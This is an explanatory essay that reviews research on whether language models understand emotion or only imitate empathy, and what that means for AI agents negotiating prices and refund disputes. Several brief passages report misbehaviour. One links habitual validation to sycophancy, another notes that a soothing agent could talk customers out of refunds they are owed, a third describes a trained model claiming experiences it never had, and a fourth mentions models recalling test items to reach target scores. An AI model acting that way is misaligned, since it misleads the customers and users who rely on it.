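# Whether AI agents understand emotion or imitate empathy, and what this does to their tone and concessions in negotiation

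## What affective understanding means, and how emotion works in human bargaining

When large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reply to people who are upset, readers often rate the replies as highly empathic. Firms and private buyers also use these models as agents that act for them over many turns, for example by haggling over a price, answering a complaint or proposing a settlement. Researchers disagree about what produces the empathic wording. Some think the models imitate a pattern in human writing, while others think they have real competence at working out what people feel and why. More recent research looks inside the models for representations of emotion that change what they write. Negotiation is a useful place to compare these views because a negotiator who misreads anger or distress usually gets a worse outcome.

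Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle complaints. A customer writes, partly in capitals, that a $300 pair of headphones has stopped working after seven weeks and that the shop ignored two earlier messages. The customer says they will accept only a full refund and will otherwise dispute the charge with the bank. The shop's policy allows full refunds for thirty days. After that, the agent may offer a repair or up to $100 in store credit.

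The agent might do four different things with this anger. It might recognise it, for which the capital letters are nearly enough. It might explain it, by working out that the customer is angry at the silence as well as the fault, and that another stock reply will probably make matters worse. It might share it, and feel the customer's distress. Or it might use it to choose an offer, by inferring which settlements this customer would accept and how they would react to an apology or a firm refusal.

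Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what another person feels and why, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. Affective understanding means grasping what an emotion is about, what caused it and what it will lead to, and it is disputed whether anyone can do that without feeling anything. Strategic emotional reasoning means using that understanding over several turns, in offers as well as in words. People often have some of these abilities without others. A con artist can explain a victim's fear and exploit it without sharing it, and a friend may share someone's anger but be wrong about its cause. A sentence like "I understand how frustrating this must be" doesn't show which of these abilities the speaker has, because it can also be a stock phrase.

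A model learns to write such sentences in broadly two stages. First, it learns to predict text from an enormous quantity of human writing. After each guess at the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word), an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. The writing includes novels, advice columns, complaint threads and negotiation manuals, so training favours anything in the model that tracks what makes people angry and what they write next. The question is whether this amounts to understanding or to a very large stock of patterns. In the second stage, called post-training, the developer trains the model on examples of good replies and on people's judgements of which replies they prefer, until it acts as a helpful assistant. This stage matters for the refund case because an angry customer likes both a soothing reply and a refund.

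### The terms of a price negotiation

Suppose a seller paid $600 for a laptop and is asking $1,000, and a buyer is willing to pay up to $900. Each side has a reservation price, the worst price it will accept before walking away: $600 for the seller (assuming the seller won't take a loss) and $900 for the buyer. Any price between the two leaves both better off than no deal. At $750, each gains $150, while at $880, the seller gains $280 and the buyer $20. The asking price is above the buyer's limit, so the seller has to lower it for them to reach a deal.

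A concession is a move from one's last offer towards the other side's position. If the seller comes down from $1,000 to $880, that is a concession of $120. The buyer could now accept the price, but the seller does not know this because the buyer's limit is private. The seller's cost is private too, and most of the skill in bargaining is estimating the other side's limit while revealing little about one's own.

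Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*, set up their negotiations between AI agents in the same way. The seller's agent sees a wholesale cost, the buyer's agent sees a budget, and neither sees the other's figure. They measure the concession slope, which is the seller's average price cut per round, and the deal rate, which is the share of negotiations that end in agreement. A high deal rate is not always a good sign, because a seller who drops to $600 as soon as the buyer seems unhappy will close nearly every sale and earn nothing. Sometimes no price suits both sides. In one of the two budget conditions, the buyer's budget is 80 per cent of the seller's cost, which for the laptop would be $480. The right choice then is to walk away, however pleasant or upset the other party may be.

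### How one side's anger moves the other

If the buyer reacts angrily to the offer of $880, the seller may conclude that the buyer's limit is lower than it seemed, perhaps $800, and cut the price again. Or the seller may get annoyed and refuse to move. Van Kleef et al. present the Emotions as Social Information model, which covers both responses. The model assumes that people use others' emotions to make sense of ambiguous situations. An emotion display can work through inference, when the observer draws a conclusion from it, or through the observer's own emotional reaction, as when anger spreads to the person who receives it or frightens them. In the laptop sale, the two routes lead to opposite behaviour. Van Kleef et al. argue that emotional reactions best explain what happens in cooperative settings and that inference matters more in competitive ones.

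*The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead, 2004) reports the three studies that form the experimental basis for the inference route. Van Kleef's doctoral thesis, *Emotion in social conflict* (2004), describes them most fully. In the first study, 128 students at the University of Amsterdam each played the seller of a consignment of mobile phones and bargained by computer over price, warranty and service contract. A chart showed how many points each outcome was worth, up to a total of 760. Points were converted into lottery tickets only for students who reached an agreement, so they had reason both to hold out for a better deal and to settle.

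The buyer was a program that made the same sequence of offers to everyone. After three of the six rounds, the student saw a note of what the buyer meant to offer next, and believed the buyer didn't know this. For some students the note also included an angry remark ("this offer makes me really angry"), for others it expressed contentment, and for the rest it gave only the offer. Students facing the angry buyer lowered their demands by 210 points between the first round and the last, compared with 173 for those facing the unemotional buyer and 122 for those facing the happy one.

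Students who faced an angry buyer reported more anger themselves and formed a much worse impression of the buyer, but they still conceded more. Earlier research had found that angry negotiators concede less, so if catching the buyer's mood had driven the students' behaviour, those with an angry buyer should have conceded less.

To find out why, the researchers repeated the task with 103 students and varied how much the buyer conceded. Anger had a very large effect when the buyer made only small concessions: students came down by 240 points for an angry buyer and 73 for a happy one. When the buyer made large concessions, they came down by 208 and 166 points, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. This fits the idea that people use the other side's mood to judge its limit, and need it less when generous offers already show that a deal is close.

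The students' own estimates of the buyer's limit also support this explanation, though less firmly than the article's abstract suggests with its claim that this inference "caused" the effect. When the buyer made only small concessions, students judged the angry buyer's limit to be tougher than the happy buyer's (8.98 against 7.17 on a 15-level scale), but this judgement accounted for only part of the difference in the students' concessions. The analysis covers only the small-concession condition, with roughly fifteen people for each mood, because the study's 93 usable participants were spread over six conditions.

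The last of the three experiments is the most relevant to an agent that receives angry messages. In the first two, the students thought they were reading the buyer's private feelings, but people in real negotiations mostly see emotions that the other side has chosen to show and sometimes feigns. So van Kleef gave 77 students both the buyer's private notes and messages that the buyer knowingly sent. When the messages were friendly, students again demanded less from a privately angry buyer than from a happy one, with averages of 465 and 541 points. When the messages were angry, the private feeling made no difference (532 and 522). Angry messages also raised the students' fear from 1.51 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, and van Kleef's explanation is that frightened people paid less attention to what the buyer really felt.

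This result fits poorly with the simple rule that anger wins concessions. The buyer who did best was privately angry but outwardly pleasant, and the buyer who sent angry messages did no better for actually feeling angry. The furious customer in the refund case is much more like the sender of angry messages than the buyer whose feelings show by accident.

### When anger backfires

The effect of anger also depends on its target. Some studies find that anger makes the other side more cooperative, while others find that friendliness does. Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) explain this conflict by distinguishing anger about an offer from anger at a person. In their account, anger about an offer ("That price is outrageous") gives the other party some information about the negotiator's limits and draws larger concessions than happiness does. Anger at the person ("You are a crook") reveals little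 about what price would be acceptable and draws smaller concessions than happiness does.

Mutual anger seems to bring negotiators little benefit. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in *Conflict Management*, describes a comparison of negotiators who felt angry and uncompassionate towards each other with others on better terms. The angry negotiators found fewer trades that benefited both sides, claimed no more for themselves, and had less wish to deal with each other again.

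These findings mostly concern deals, where two parties negotiate over a possible gain and either can go elsewhere. A dispute is a negotiation over a past wrong. One party has made a claim, the other has rejected it, and blame and anger are present from the start. The parties can't simply find someone else to negotiate with, because the wrong ties them to each other. The refund case is a dispute, so the phone experiments alone are a poor guide to it.

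Friedman, Anderson and colleagues examined 355 real disputes between eBay users who had asked for an online mediator in *The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution* (2004). They measured the share of angry words in each party's opening comments and checked whether both later accepted a settlement. Angrier complaints got angrier replies and were less likely to end in a settlement. Complainants who initially showed some willingness to resolve the matter tended to get the same in return, and their cases settled more often.

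The one exception was when the other party was vulnerable, which on eBay meant already having a bad reputation and fearing a worse one. Friedman and colleagues had predicted that anger would help against such people, but found only that it did not reduce the chances of settlement. Counting words like "hate" is a crude way to measure anger, and it cannot distinguish real fury from a tactic, though the researchers assumed that most of it was real. But the eBay users had their own money and reputations at stake, unlike the Amsterdam students.

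A much larger and more recent collection of conversations closely resembles the refund case. Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, analysed 2,025 text conversations in which paid volunteers acted out a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer believes the seller sent the wrong jersey and wants a refund. The seller believes the advertisement was accurate, and each has posted a bad review of the other. Nineteen per cent of these disputes ended without agreement, compared with 3 per cent of the conversations in an earlier deal-making collection. The two collections also differ in subject matter, which may explain part of the gap. But within the disputes, the failure rate ranged from 6 per cent where the parties reported the least frustration to 33 per cent where they reported the most.

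Rakshit and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-4o, score the emotion in every turn. Buyers started out angrier than sellers whether or not the talks later failed, but sellers responded differently in the two groups. In the failed disputes, sellers answered anger with anger, and both sides grew angrier. In the disputes that settled, sellers stayed calm and showed more compassion early on, and the buyers' anger faded. The sellers' calm may not have caused the settlements, because a seller who had already decided to be generous would probably also write more kindly. Settlement also doesn't show which side gave up more. An agent could resolve every dispute by refunding every angry customer, at the shop's expense.

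These findings suggest that an AI negotiator that understands anger will treat it as information about limits and credibility. In the refund case, it would try to work out whether the customer might accept a repair plus some credit, how serious the threat to go to the bank is, and whether the shop's records contain the two unanswered messages. If they do, part of the anger has a cause that the shop can fix without breaking its own policy. An agent that only soothes will write the same warm apology and make the same offer whatever the answers are. If an agent only gives way, it will offer more as the customer types more words in capitals, even though nothing else has changed.

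The size of a concession alone doesn't show whether a negotiator understood the other side's emotion or simply gave in to it. The Amsterdam students gave up 210 points to a program whose offers did not depend on its supposed anger, though their inference from that anger was reasonable given what they knew. Better evidence that they were reasoning about the anger is that it affected them much less once the buyer's generous offers had made it uninformative.

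## The case that the empathy is imitation

People who think a model only imitates empathy usually argue in one of two ways. Philosophers and psychologists argue that empathy requires feeling or caring, and that a model does neither, so its empathy is only apparent, however good the reply. Language researchers examine the replies and find that they follow a formula. The two claims are independent. A model might feel nothing and still work out why the customer with the broken headphones is furious, or it might vary its wording without understanding anything.

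### The argument that empathy requires feeling or caring

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather argue in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2021) that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". They limit the claim to medicine, where they think a patient's recovery partly depends on a doctor's or nurse's empathy. They grant that AI may become quite good at cognitive empathy, but this worries them because psychopaths can also read other people's emotions well and feel no remorse about using what they learn.

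They deny that a machine could do what an empathic doctor does. On their account, the doctor imagines how this moment feels to this patient, guided by the doctor's own emotional responses. A patient who mentions a recurring headache in an anxious voice is often giving a hint, and will say more if the doctor seems to register it. Doctors notice the anxiety because they feel moved by it. A machine, they argue, can only represent a hypothetical patient and apply that representation to the real one by a rule. They support this with Wittgenstein's point that people don't discover they are sad by noticing their own drooping heads. People therefore can't be recognising sadness in others by matching someone else's droop to their own, so empathy is more immediate than that kind of inference.

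Montemayor and colleagues reject the idea that a machine could get the same results without empathy, through a substitute they call "empathy*". They argue that someone who wants to help a patient looks for what the patient needs, whereas a system without that intention could pick out the right details only by accident. They say it would be reckless to leave vulnerable people in the care of such a system.

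The argument isn't meant to rest on consciousness. Montemayor and colleagues write that a person giving empathy needs attention to the other person and a motive to help, but no particular conscious feeling, and they extend their conclusion to future machines that might be conscious. This is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that empathy is based on biological, conscious experience, but it means the argument depends on AI having no motives of the relevant kind. They wrote this in 2021, before developers had trained the current sort of chatbot to act as a helpful assistant. Whether post-training gives a model anything that deserves to be called an intention to help is disputed, and the meaning of the word "empathy" can't settle it. The point from Wittgenstein has a similar gap. It counts against a machine that compares other people's expressions with its own inner states, but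 a language model doesn't obviously work that way. It has learned from text how people's circumstances, words and feelings go together.

Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, is the other standard reference for this view. Perry and three co-authors restate the argument in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024), where much of it concerns what empathy demands of the person giving it. A friend who listens for an hour gives up the hour and takes on some of the distress. People limit this effort and tend to save it for those close to them, so their listening is evidence that you matter to them. A model gives up almost nothing to reply, and a stranger who typed the same words would get the same warmth. Rubin and colleagues expect AI to recognise emotions well, but they think its claim to share a feeling is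 untrue and that its kindness can't show that the recipient is important to anyone.

The argument from cost applies quite well to the refund case. An apology that took two seconds to generate gives the customer little evidence of how seriously the shop takes the complaint. However, the shop can also spend money or staff time on the complaint. A $100 store credit costs the shop the same whether a person or an AI agent offers it, and so does an employee's afternoon spent tracing the two lost messages. The argument also assumes that recipients know whether they are talking to a person or an AI agent, and that they value a reply for the time, effort or money the sender put into it. Rubin and colleagues say that most of their proposal is theoretical and needs testing.

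Other critics focus on the relationship between the AI and the person it serves. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, an article in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, argues that patients are entitled to mutual recognition, which is more basic than empathy and which a chatbot can't give. *Why care resists coding* adds that medical AI has no role in which it must answer for what it does. An angry customer might likewise object to an agent that writes "I take full responsibility", because the shop can take responsibility but the agent can't.

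### Whether the recipient needs the empathy to be real

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, decline to join this debate. They ask instead what people gain from expressions of empathy, real or not. Users of the companion app Replika form deep attachments to what they know is software. People often disclose more to a virtual agent than to a person, because they worry less about being judged, and they feel just as good afterwards. In the team's own trials, ChatGPT didn't tire of expressing empathy or favour one ethnic or religious group over another, as people tend to. (These were informal trials with prompts based on classic psychology experiments.)

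This weakens the practical side of Montemayor and colleagues' case, though it doesn't show that they are wrong about what empathy is, and Inzlicht and colleagues don't say it does. The medical benefits that Montemayor and colleagues cite depend on what patients perceive. Those who sense that a doctor is worried about them are more likely to follow the treatment. A convincing imitation might produce the same effect, at least until the patient finds out. Montemayor and colleagues answer that deceiving patients is wrong, and that nobody has shown the same benefits in patients who know they are talking to a machine. They would accept a smart journal that comments on people's feelings, provided nobody called it empathy.

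BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) describes nine studies with over 6,000 participants, who found the same AI-generated reply more supportive and caring when they thought a person had written it. The benefit to the recipient therefore depends partly on who they believe is speaking. Since the effect comes from that belief, a bored employee pasting in a stock apology would benefit from it as much as a sincere one.

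Inzlicht and colleagues also list risks, two of which apply directly to bargaining. Unconditional empathy may encourage behaviour that deserves criticism, and people who feel cared for may start to put the interests of the AI's makers before their own. In the refund case, a soothing agent could talk a customer out of something the shop owes them.

Some tasks require more real feeling than others. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) separates uses such as long-term therapy, where patients need to feel truly cared for, from those where they mainly need help. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, the plan for a research review, objects that the "it cannot feel" argument sets a stricter standard than health care normally does. Health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding.

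Resolving a refund dispute requires little shared feeling but a good deal of cognitive empathy, and Montemayor and colleagues accept that machines may be capable of cognitive empathy. So their argument could be correct and still leave open whether an AI negotiator understands the other side.

### A template for empathic replies

The replies themselves provide more direct evidence about understanding. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) investigates why people rate models' replies so highly. It sorts phrases by what they do for the reader into ten tactics: expressing a feeling ("I'm so sorry"), validating the reader's feelings, encouraging the reader, paraphrasing what the reader wrote, suggesting a different way of seeing the situation, disclosing a similar experience, giving information, giving advice, offering to help personally,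 and asking a question.

In the first of two studies, 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies to Reddit posts about relationships, work, mental health and similar troubles. The researchers asked them to reply as a close friend would, with as much empathy as they could. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each answered 101 posts in the role of a "peer supporter". Human raters then labelled the tactics in the replies phrase by phrase. The second study took 1,000 Reddit posts and compared the top-voted human comment on each with 2,962 replies from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-32B. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled the tactics in these replies. Together the studies cover 3,265 AI replies and 1,290 human ones.

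Most of the AI replies open in the same way:

1. The reply may start with an expression of feeling.
2. It paraphrases and validates, once or several times and in either order.
3. It may add another expression of feeling, or some encouragement.
4. It moves on to a run of advice, information and further paraphrase.

A reply to the furious customer could follow these steps exactly:

> I'm so sorry to hear this. It's completely understandable that you're upset about your headphones failing after seven weeks. You've been very patient. You could send them to our repair centre, where most repairs take about ten days.

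The apology is the optional expression of feeling. "It's completely understandable" is validation, and the rest of that sentence is paraphrase. The remark about patience is encouragement, and the last sentence gives advice and then information. The reply is pleasant, but it never mentions the two ignored messages.

Gueorguieva and colleagues also tested a longer pattern, which goes on alternating between practical help and emotional support. These are the shares of replies that each pattern matched:

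| Writer | Opening pattern | Longer pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology graduates (study 1) | 61% | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (study 1) | 88% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 (study 1) | 92% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 (study 1) | 91% | 90% |
| Reddit commenters (study 2) | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-4o (study 2) | 72% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 (study 2) | 88% | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B (study 2) | 62% | 60% |

A single sentence such as "It's understandable that you're upset about the headphones" is enough to match the opening pattern, because paraphrase counts in both the second step and the fourth. The longer pattern is better evidence of a formula because, where it matches a model's reply, it accounts for 81 to 92 per cent of the tactics in that reply.

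The gap between models and people also depends heavily on which people. Psychology graduates who were trying to be empathic matched the opening five times as often as Reddit commenters, who were just answering a stranger. The commenters talked about their own experience in 68 per cent of their replies, the graduates in 17 per cent, and the first study's models never. Qwen3-32B, in the second study, fitted the opening about as often as the graduates had in the first. The posts and the method of marking differed, so that comparison is rough, but it suggests that part of the "AI template" is simply what deliberate, trained empathy looks like in writing. (A few of the graduates may also have used AI, which the researchers couldn't rule out.)

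The models were also told to stay within 150 words, while the graduates had no limit, and a tight limit might leave less room for questions and digressions. But it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 Turbo's replies averaged 234 words, the same as the graduates', and 88 per cent of its replies still fitted the opening.

A more serious problem is that each model is in effect one writer answering many posts, while the human replies come from many writers. Pooled replies from many people would look varied even if each person had very fixed habits. A fairer test would measure how much each graduate repeated themselves across the ten or more replies they wrote. However, the three models in the first study come from different companies, and their pooled replies still don't vary much.

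### Whether a formula rules out understanding

Gueorguieva and colleagues describe the template without judging it, and they don't conclude that the models understand nothing. They point out that the replies, unlike a recorded voicemail message, refer back to what the person wrote. But they think that answering many kinds of trouble in the same way implies some insensitivity to context. They also suggest that this may help explain sycophancy, since a model that validates by habit will validate people who are wrong.

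Following a template doesn't show that a writer lacks understanding, because people who understand also follow patterns. Doctors learn set steps for breaking bad news, and complaint handlers work from scripts. Howick (2025), in *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, says the machines succeed because "we've turned doctors into robots". If following a formula were a sign of not understanding, the psychology graduates would have understood the posts less well than the Reddit commenters did, which is hard to believe.

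The tactics also describe only the shape of a reply. Here is another answer to the same customer:

> I'm sorry. You wrote to us twice and nobody answered, so it makes sense that you've stopped trusting us to fix this. You were right to keep pressing. The refund period ended after thirty days, but you could choose a repair or $100 in store credit.

This reply goes through the same four steps, so counting tactics would hardly distinguish it from the earlier one. But its writer identified a cause of the anger that the first reply missed, and told the customer what their situation is. Any evidence of understanding is in the content of the paraphrase, and a single reply gives only limited evidence because a model can produce a decent paraphrase by copying the customer's own words. A better test would keep the anger the same, change its cause, and check whether the reply and the offer change too.

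In the first study, the models asked a question in only 1 to 11 per cent of their replies, which is more worrying for negotiation than the template. A negotiator who doesn't know whether the customer would rather have a repair or store credit needs to ask. But the models were writing a single message to someone who would never answer, so a question had little use. The study was about emotional support, so the models also had nothing to offer, and the offer is often the most important part of a reply in a dispute.

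### Repetition from one turn to the next

*Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found that language models repeated the same ten tactics from one turn to the next more often than people did. It compared 322 real conversations in which people sought emotional support from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2 with 50 conversations between people. The probability that a tactic in one turn appeared again in the next, which the paper calls stickiness, was between 0.50 and 0.56 for the models and 0.27 for the human supporters. The two groups showed no real difference on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, so a model can change what it is talking about and still repeat the same tactics.

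The charge that a model fails to respond to new information is stronger than the charge that it follows a template. If a customer rejects store credit and says they have had enough apologies, an agent that apologises and recommends the credit again either hasn't understood the customer or can't act on what they said.

Part of the gap probably comes from length. The human supporters wrote about 21 words a turn and used about two tactics. If someone picked two of the ten tactics at random each turn, any given tactic would recur in the next turn 20 per cent of the time. With five tactics a turn, the figure would be 50 per cent. Long replies therefore look repetitive even when the writer has no habit of repeating tactics. Zhan and colleagues partly meet this objection by also checking how often each tactic appears after a turn that lacked it. Whether the previous turn used a tactic made little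 difference for the human supporters but a large difference for the models. Some of the difference for the models could come from the users, since a person who asks for advice in every message will rightly get it in every reply.

It is also unclear how much the repetition bothers people. In the 69 conversations that users rated afterwards, those who got more repetitive support were somewhat less willing to use the system again (a correlation of −0.29). The links with their sense of success, their engagement and how positive they found the interaction were too weak to be statistically reliable. Developers have since replaced all three models, along with the newer ones in the template study, so the exact figures may not apply to the agents that firms use now.

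### Training a model to vary its tactics

Zhan and colleagues then tried to train the repetition away with a method called MINT (Multi-turn Inter-tactic Novelty Training). The model writes eight candidate replies to the same conversation, each reply gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. One part of the score measures quality, as judged by a separate model trained on more than 36,000 comparisons between counselling replies. The other part measures novelty, which is how much the mix of tactics has changed since the supporter's previous turn.

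The novelty score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of Q(k) × log(Q(k)/P(k)) over all ten tactics, where P(k) is tactic k's share of the previous turn and Q(k) is its share of the new one. It is zero when the two mixes are the same, and it grows as the new reply uses tactics that the previous turn used little or not at all. The researchers add 0.1 to each count so that no share is zero, and they cap the score at 5. Suppose the previous turn had two sentences of validation and two of advice. A reply with the same counts scores 0. If two questions replace the advice, the score is about 1.2, and if two sentences of paraphrase also replace the validation, it is about 2.4.

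The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, and had a third model grade the empathy of their replies from 1 to 5. The 4B model's stickiness fell from 0.57 to 0.42, and its empathy grade rose from 3.75 to 4.67. The 1.7B model's grade rose by about as much, from 3.60 to 4.54, but its stickiness stayed at 0.51. Both models gave less unrequested advice and did much more to draw the other person out.

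Rewarding quality alone also raised the grades, to 4.62 and 4.42, but it made both models more repetitive than before, with stickiness of 0.67 and 0.65. This suggests the formula may come from training a model only on how good each reply is, since that doesn't discourage the model from repeating what has just scored well.

Stickiness also fell without training, to 0.40 in both models, when the researchers told them which tactics had come up in earlier turns and asked them to favour others. The grades rose much less than with training. Zhan and colleagues write in their abstract that MINT beat every alternative on both measures, but this instruction did slightly better on repetition. The untrained models could therefore already vary their tactics, but didn't do so unprompted.

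Another version of the training, which rewarded variety within each reply instead of change between replies, went wrong. The models packed nearly nine of the ten tactics into every turn and began to shift the focus to themselves. The 4B model's score for shifting focus rose from 1.08 to 4.23 out of 5, on a scale whose guide gives "I have been in that position as well" as an example. No language model has lost a job or been through a divorce, so this is probably the sceptics' best example in either study of empathic phrasing with nothing behind it.

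MINT is only a partial reply to the sceptics. Zhan and colleagues conclude that models lack only the ability to vary their moves over a conversation, not empathy itself. The results show that developers can reduce the repetition, at least in one small model. But the same software rewarded novelty in training and measured repetition in the test. The models also never talked to live users. Each test reply continued a conversation in which a person had written the supporter's earlier turns.

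A larger problem is that the novelty score rewards any change of tactics, whether or not the conversation calls for one. An agent that alternated between validation and advice, whatever the customer wrote, would earn that reward every time. The quality score counteracts this because it depends on what the other person has said, but neither score measures why the model changed tactics. An agent would give better evidence of understanding if it kept apologising while the apologies helped, then switched to giving a repair date once the customer wrote that they were tired of hearing "sorry".

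## The case from tests and ratings that models understand emotion

Psychologists measure emotional intelligence with tests in which the test-taker reads about a situation and picks an answer from a list, so a warm tone does not raise the score. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five of these tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people in the studies that first validated the tests.

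### What the five tests ask

Some items ask what a person feels. This invented one has the same form:

> Leila has emailed her landlord twice about a broken boiler. She finds out that he read both emails and chose not to reply. Leila is most likely to feel: (a) guilt, (b) anger, (c) relief, (d) fear, (e) pride.

The answer is anger. The test's answers come from appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion depends on how a person judges an event, and anger fits an unwelcome event that someone else caused. A few items state the emotion instead, and the test-taker has to identify the most likely cause.

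Other items ask what to do. One test describes another person's emotion at work and offers five responses, as in this invented example:

> A client calls, furious that your report is late. She needs it for a meeting tomorrow. Do you (a) agree to everything she asks for, (b) work out with her which parts she needs for the meeting and finish those tonight, (c) offer to deliver half, (d) insist that her deadline was unrealistic, or (e) suggest talking next week?

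The options represent giving way, finding a joint solution, splitting the difference, holding firm and avoiding the matter. Each is the right answer in four of the test's 20 items, so someone who always gave way would score 20 per cent. The models averaged 75 per cent. At least on a written test, they could tell when an upset person should get what they ask for and when they should not.

The last column below shows what a test-taker would score on average by guessing.

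| Test | Task | Models | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Name an emotion or its cause | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name two mixed or successive emotions | 85% | 67% | 20% |
| STEM | Choose the best action for someone who is upset | 78% | 52% | 25% |
| GECo Regulation | Choose two helpful thoughts about one's own emotion at work | 86% | 56% | 50% |
| GECo Management | Respond to someone else's emotion at work | 75% | 45% | 20% |

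The human scores are a modest standard. They come mostly from university students and people who do small paid tasks online, and on the fourth test the scores were barely better than guessing. Beating the average person on a questionnaire doesn't show that the models would beat a good mediator. The models may also have an advantage because the answer keys follow psychological theories covered in their training data. But correctly applying a theory of anger to Leila's case is a way of explaining her anger, which is all that cognitive empathy requires.

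### The items that ChatGPT-4 wrote

Schlegel and colleagues then had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, including the wrong options and the answer key. This is harder than picking an answer, because the writer has to invent a situation that would cause a given emotion. ChatGPT-4 had just worked through the originals, and the researchers had corrected its mistakes, so it had good examples to follow. To check for copying, the researchers asked 434 people to compare its 105 new scenarios with the originals. About 88 per cent of the new scenarios did not closely resemble any original.

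A further 467 people, in five groups, each took one original test and ChatGPT-4's version of it. They got 62 per cent of the original items right and 63 per cent of the new ones. People who did well on one version tended to do well on the other (an average correlation of 0.46). Participants found the new items about as clear and realistic as the originals.

The averages match, but on some tests the two versions produced very different scores. On the short form of the STEM, scores rose from 69 per cent on the original to 93 on ChatGPT-4's version, which was far too easy. On the test of mixed emotions, they fell from 68 to 47. On several items in that test, only a few people chose the answer ChatGPT-4 had marked as correct, which could mean that the items were difficult or that the answer key was wrong. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT-4 can produce a useful first draft, which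 test designers would still have to try out on people.

### Whether the models had already seen the answers

The STEU and STEM items were published in 2008, so they may have been in the models' training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and found that they could recall items from well-known psychological questionnaires and adjust their answers to reach a target score. Those questionnaires covered personality and attitudes and had no right answers to memorise, but the same could happen with a test that has them.

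Memorized answers probably don't explain the models' whole lead. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), six models scored an average of 7 percentage points lower on a familiar general-knowledge test when its questions were reworded, and almost 20 points lower in law and ethics. Even a 20-point drop would leave the models slightly ahead of people on the emotion tests. Their lead was also larger on GECo Regulation, which is copyrighted, than on the freely available STEU (30 points against 18). Copyrighted text can still end up in training data, but if the models were mainly reciting answers, their lead would more likely be larger on the freely available test.

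Another way to detect memorised answers is to change a familiar item so that the right answer changes. Researchers have done this most with theory of mind, the ability to track what other people believe and want. In a classic item, someone who can't see into a bag of popcorn reads the label "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. In 2023, the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and the model he tested still answered that the person would expect chocolate. Ullman concluded that such models probably have no theory of mind. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later reply that many of these errors disappear when the text states the physical implication, for instance that the person can see the popcorn. On this account, the models fail because they have never seen a transparent bag, and their reasoning about beliefs may be sound.

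The best protection against memorised answers is a test with new material. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, had experts write 480 items in English and Chinese and gave them to nine models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the items with fixed answers, with 57 per cent in English and 64 per cent in Chinese, but these scores were much lower than the best scores in the older tests. The comparison covers only models, so it is unclear whether memorised answers had inflated the older scores or the new items are harder.

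When a speaker hid an emotion, no model got more than 38 per cent of the English items right, though GPT-5 reached 58 per cent in Chinese. Lv and colleagues found that models repeatedly mistook restrained resistance for passive hurt. In one item, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as "immature" without giving reasons, and the colleague asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models took this for hurt, whereas the experts' answer was dissatisfaction. A negotiator who made this mistake would comfort someone who was about to refuse.

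### Newer models in real conversations

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent models with published results of this kind. Eleven people held 200 conversations with chatbots about topics such as money, friends and politics. They noted their own feelings as they went and, at each turn, ranked three possible replies. Eleven other models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read each conversation turn by turn and tried to predict these notes and rankings. The right answer is what the person reported, so knowing a theory of emotion or a published answer key would not help.

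Of the eleven models, Opus 4.7 was best at predicting which of two replies the person preferred. It was right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Five of the models tended to rank the replies in the wrong order. The task is hard for people too, and three who tried it on seven of the conversations scored between 50 and 72 per cent.

The skills were also largely separate. Opus 4.7 came first at predicting preferred replies and last at answering yes-or-no questions about how the person wanted the chatbot to behave. Accuracy in judging what the chatbot had done fell slightly as conversations went on, from 87 per cent to 83. The models were worst at tracking feelings when the person's mood got worse during the conversation, which is also when an agent handling a dispute would most need to notice the change.

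### How readers rate the replies

The other evidence for competence comes from people's ratings of AI replies. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies. Typically, people and models reply to the same account of a difficult situation, and other people rate how empathic each reply is. All 19 effect sizes favoured the AI replies, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated more empathic than a randomly chosen human one about 65 per cent of the time.

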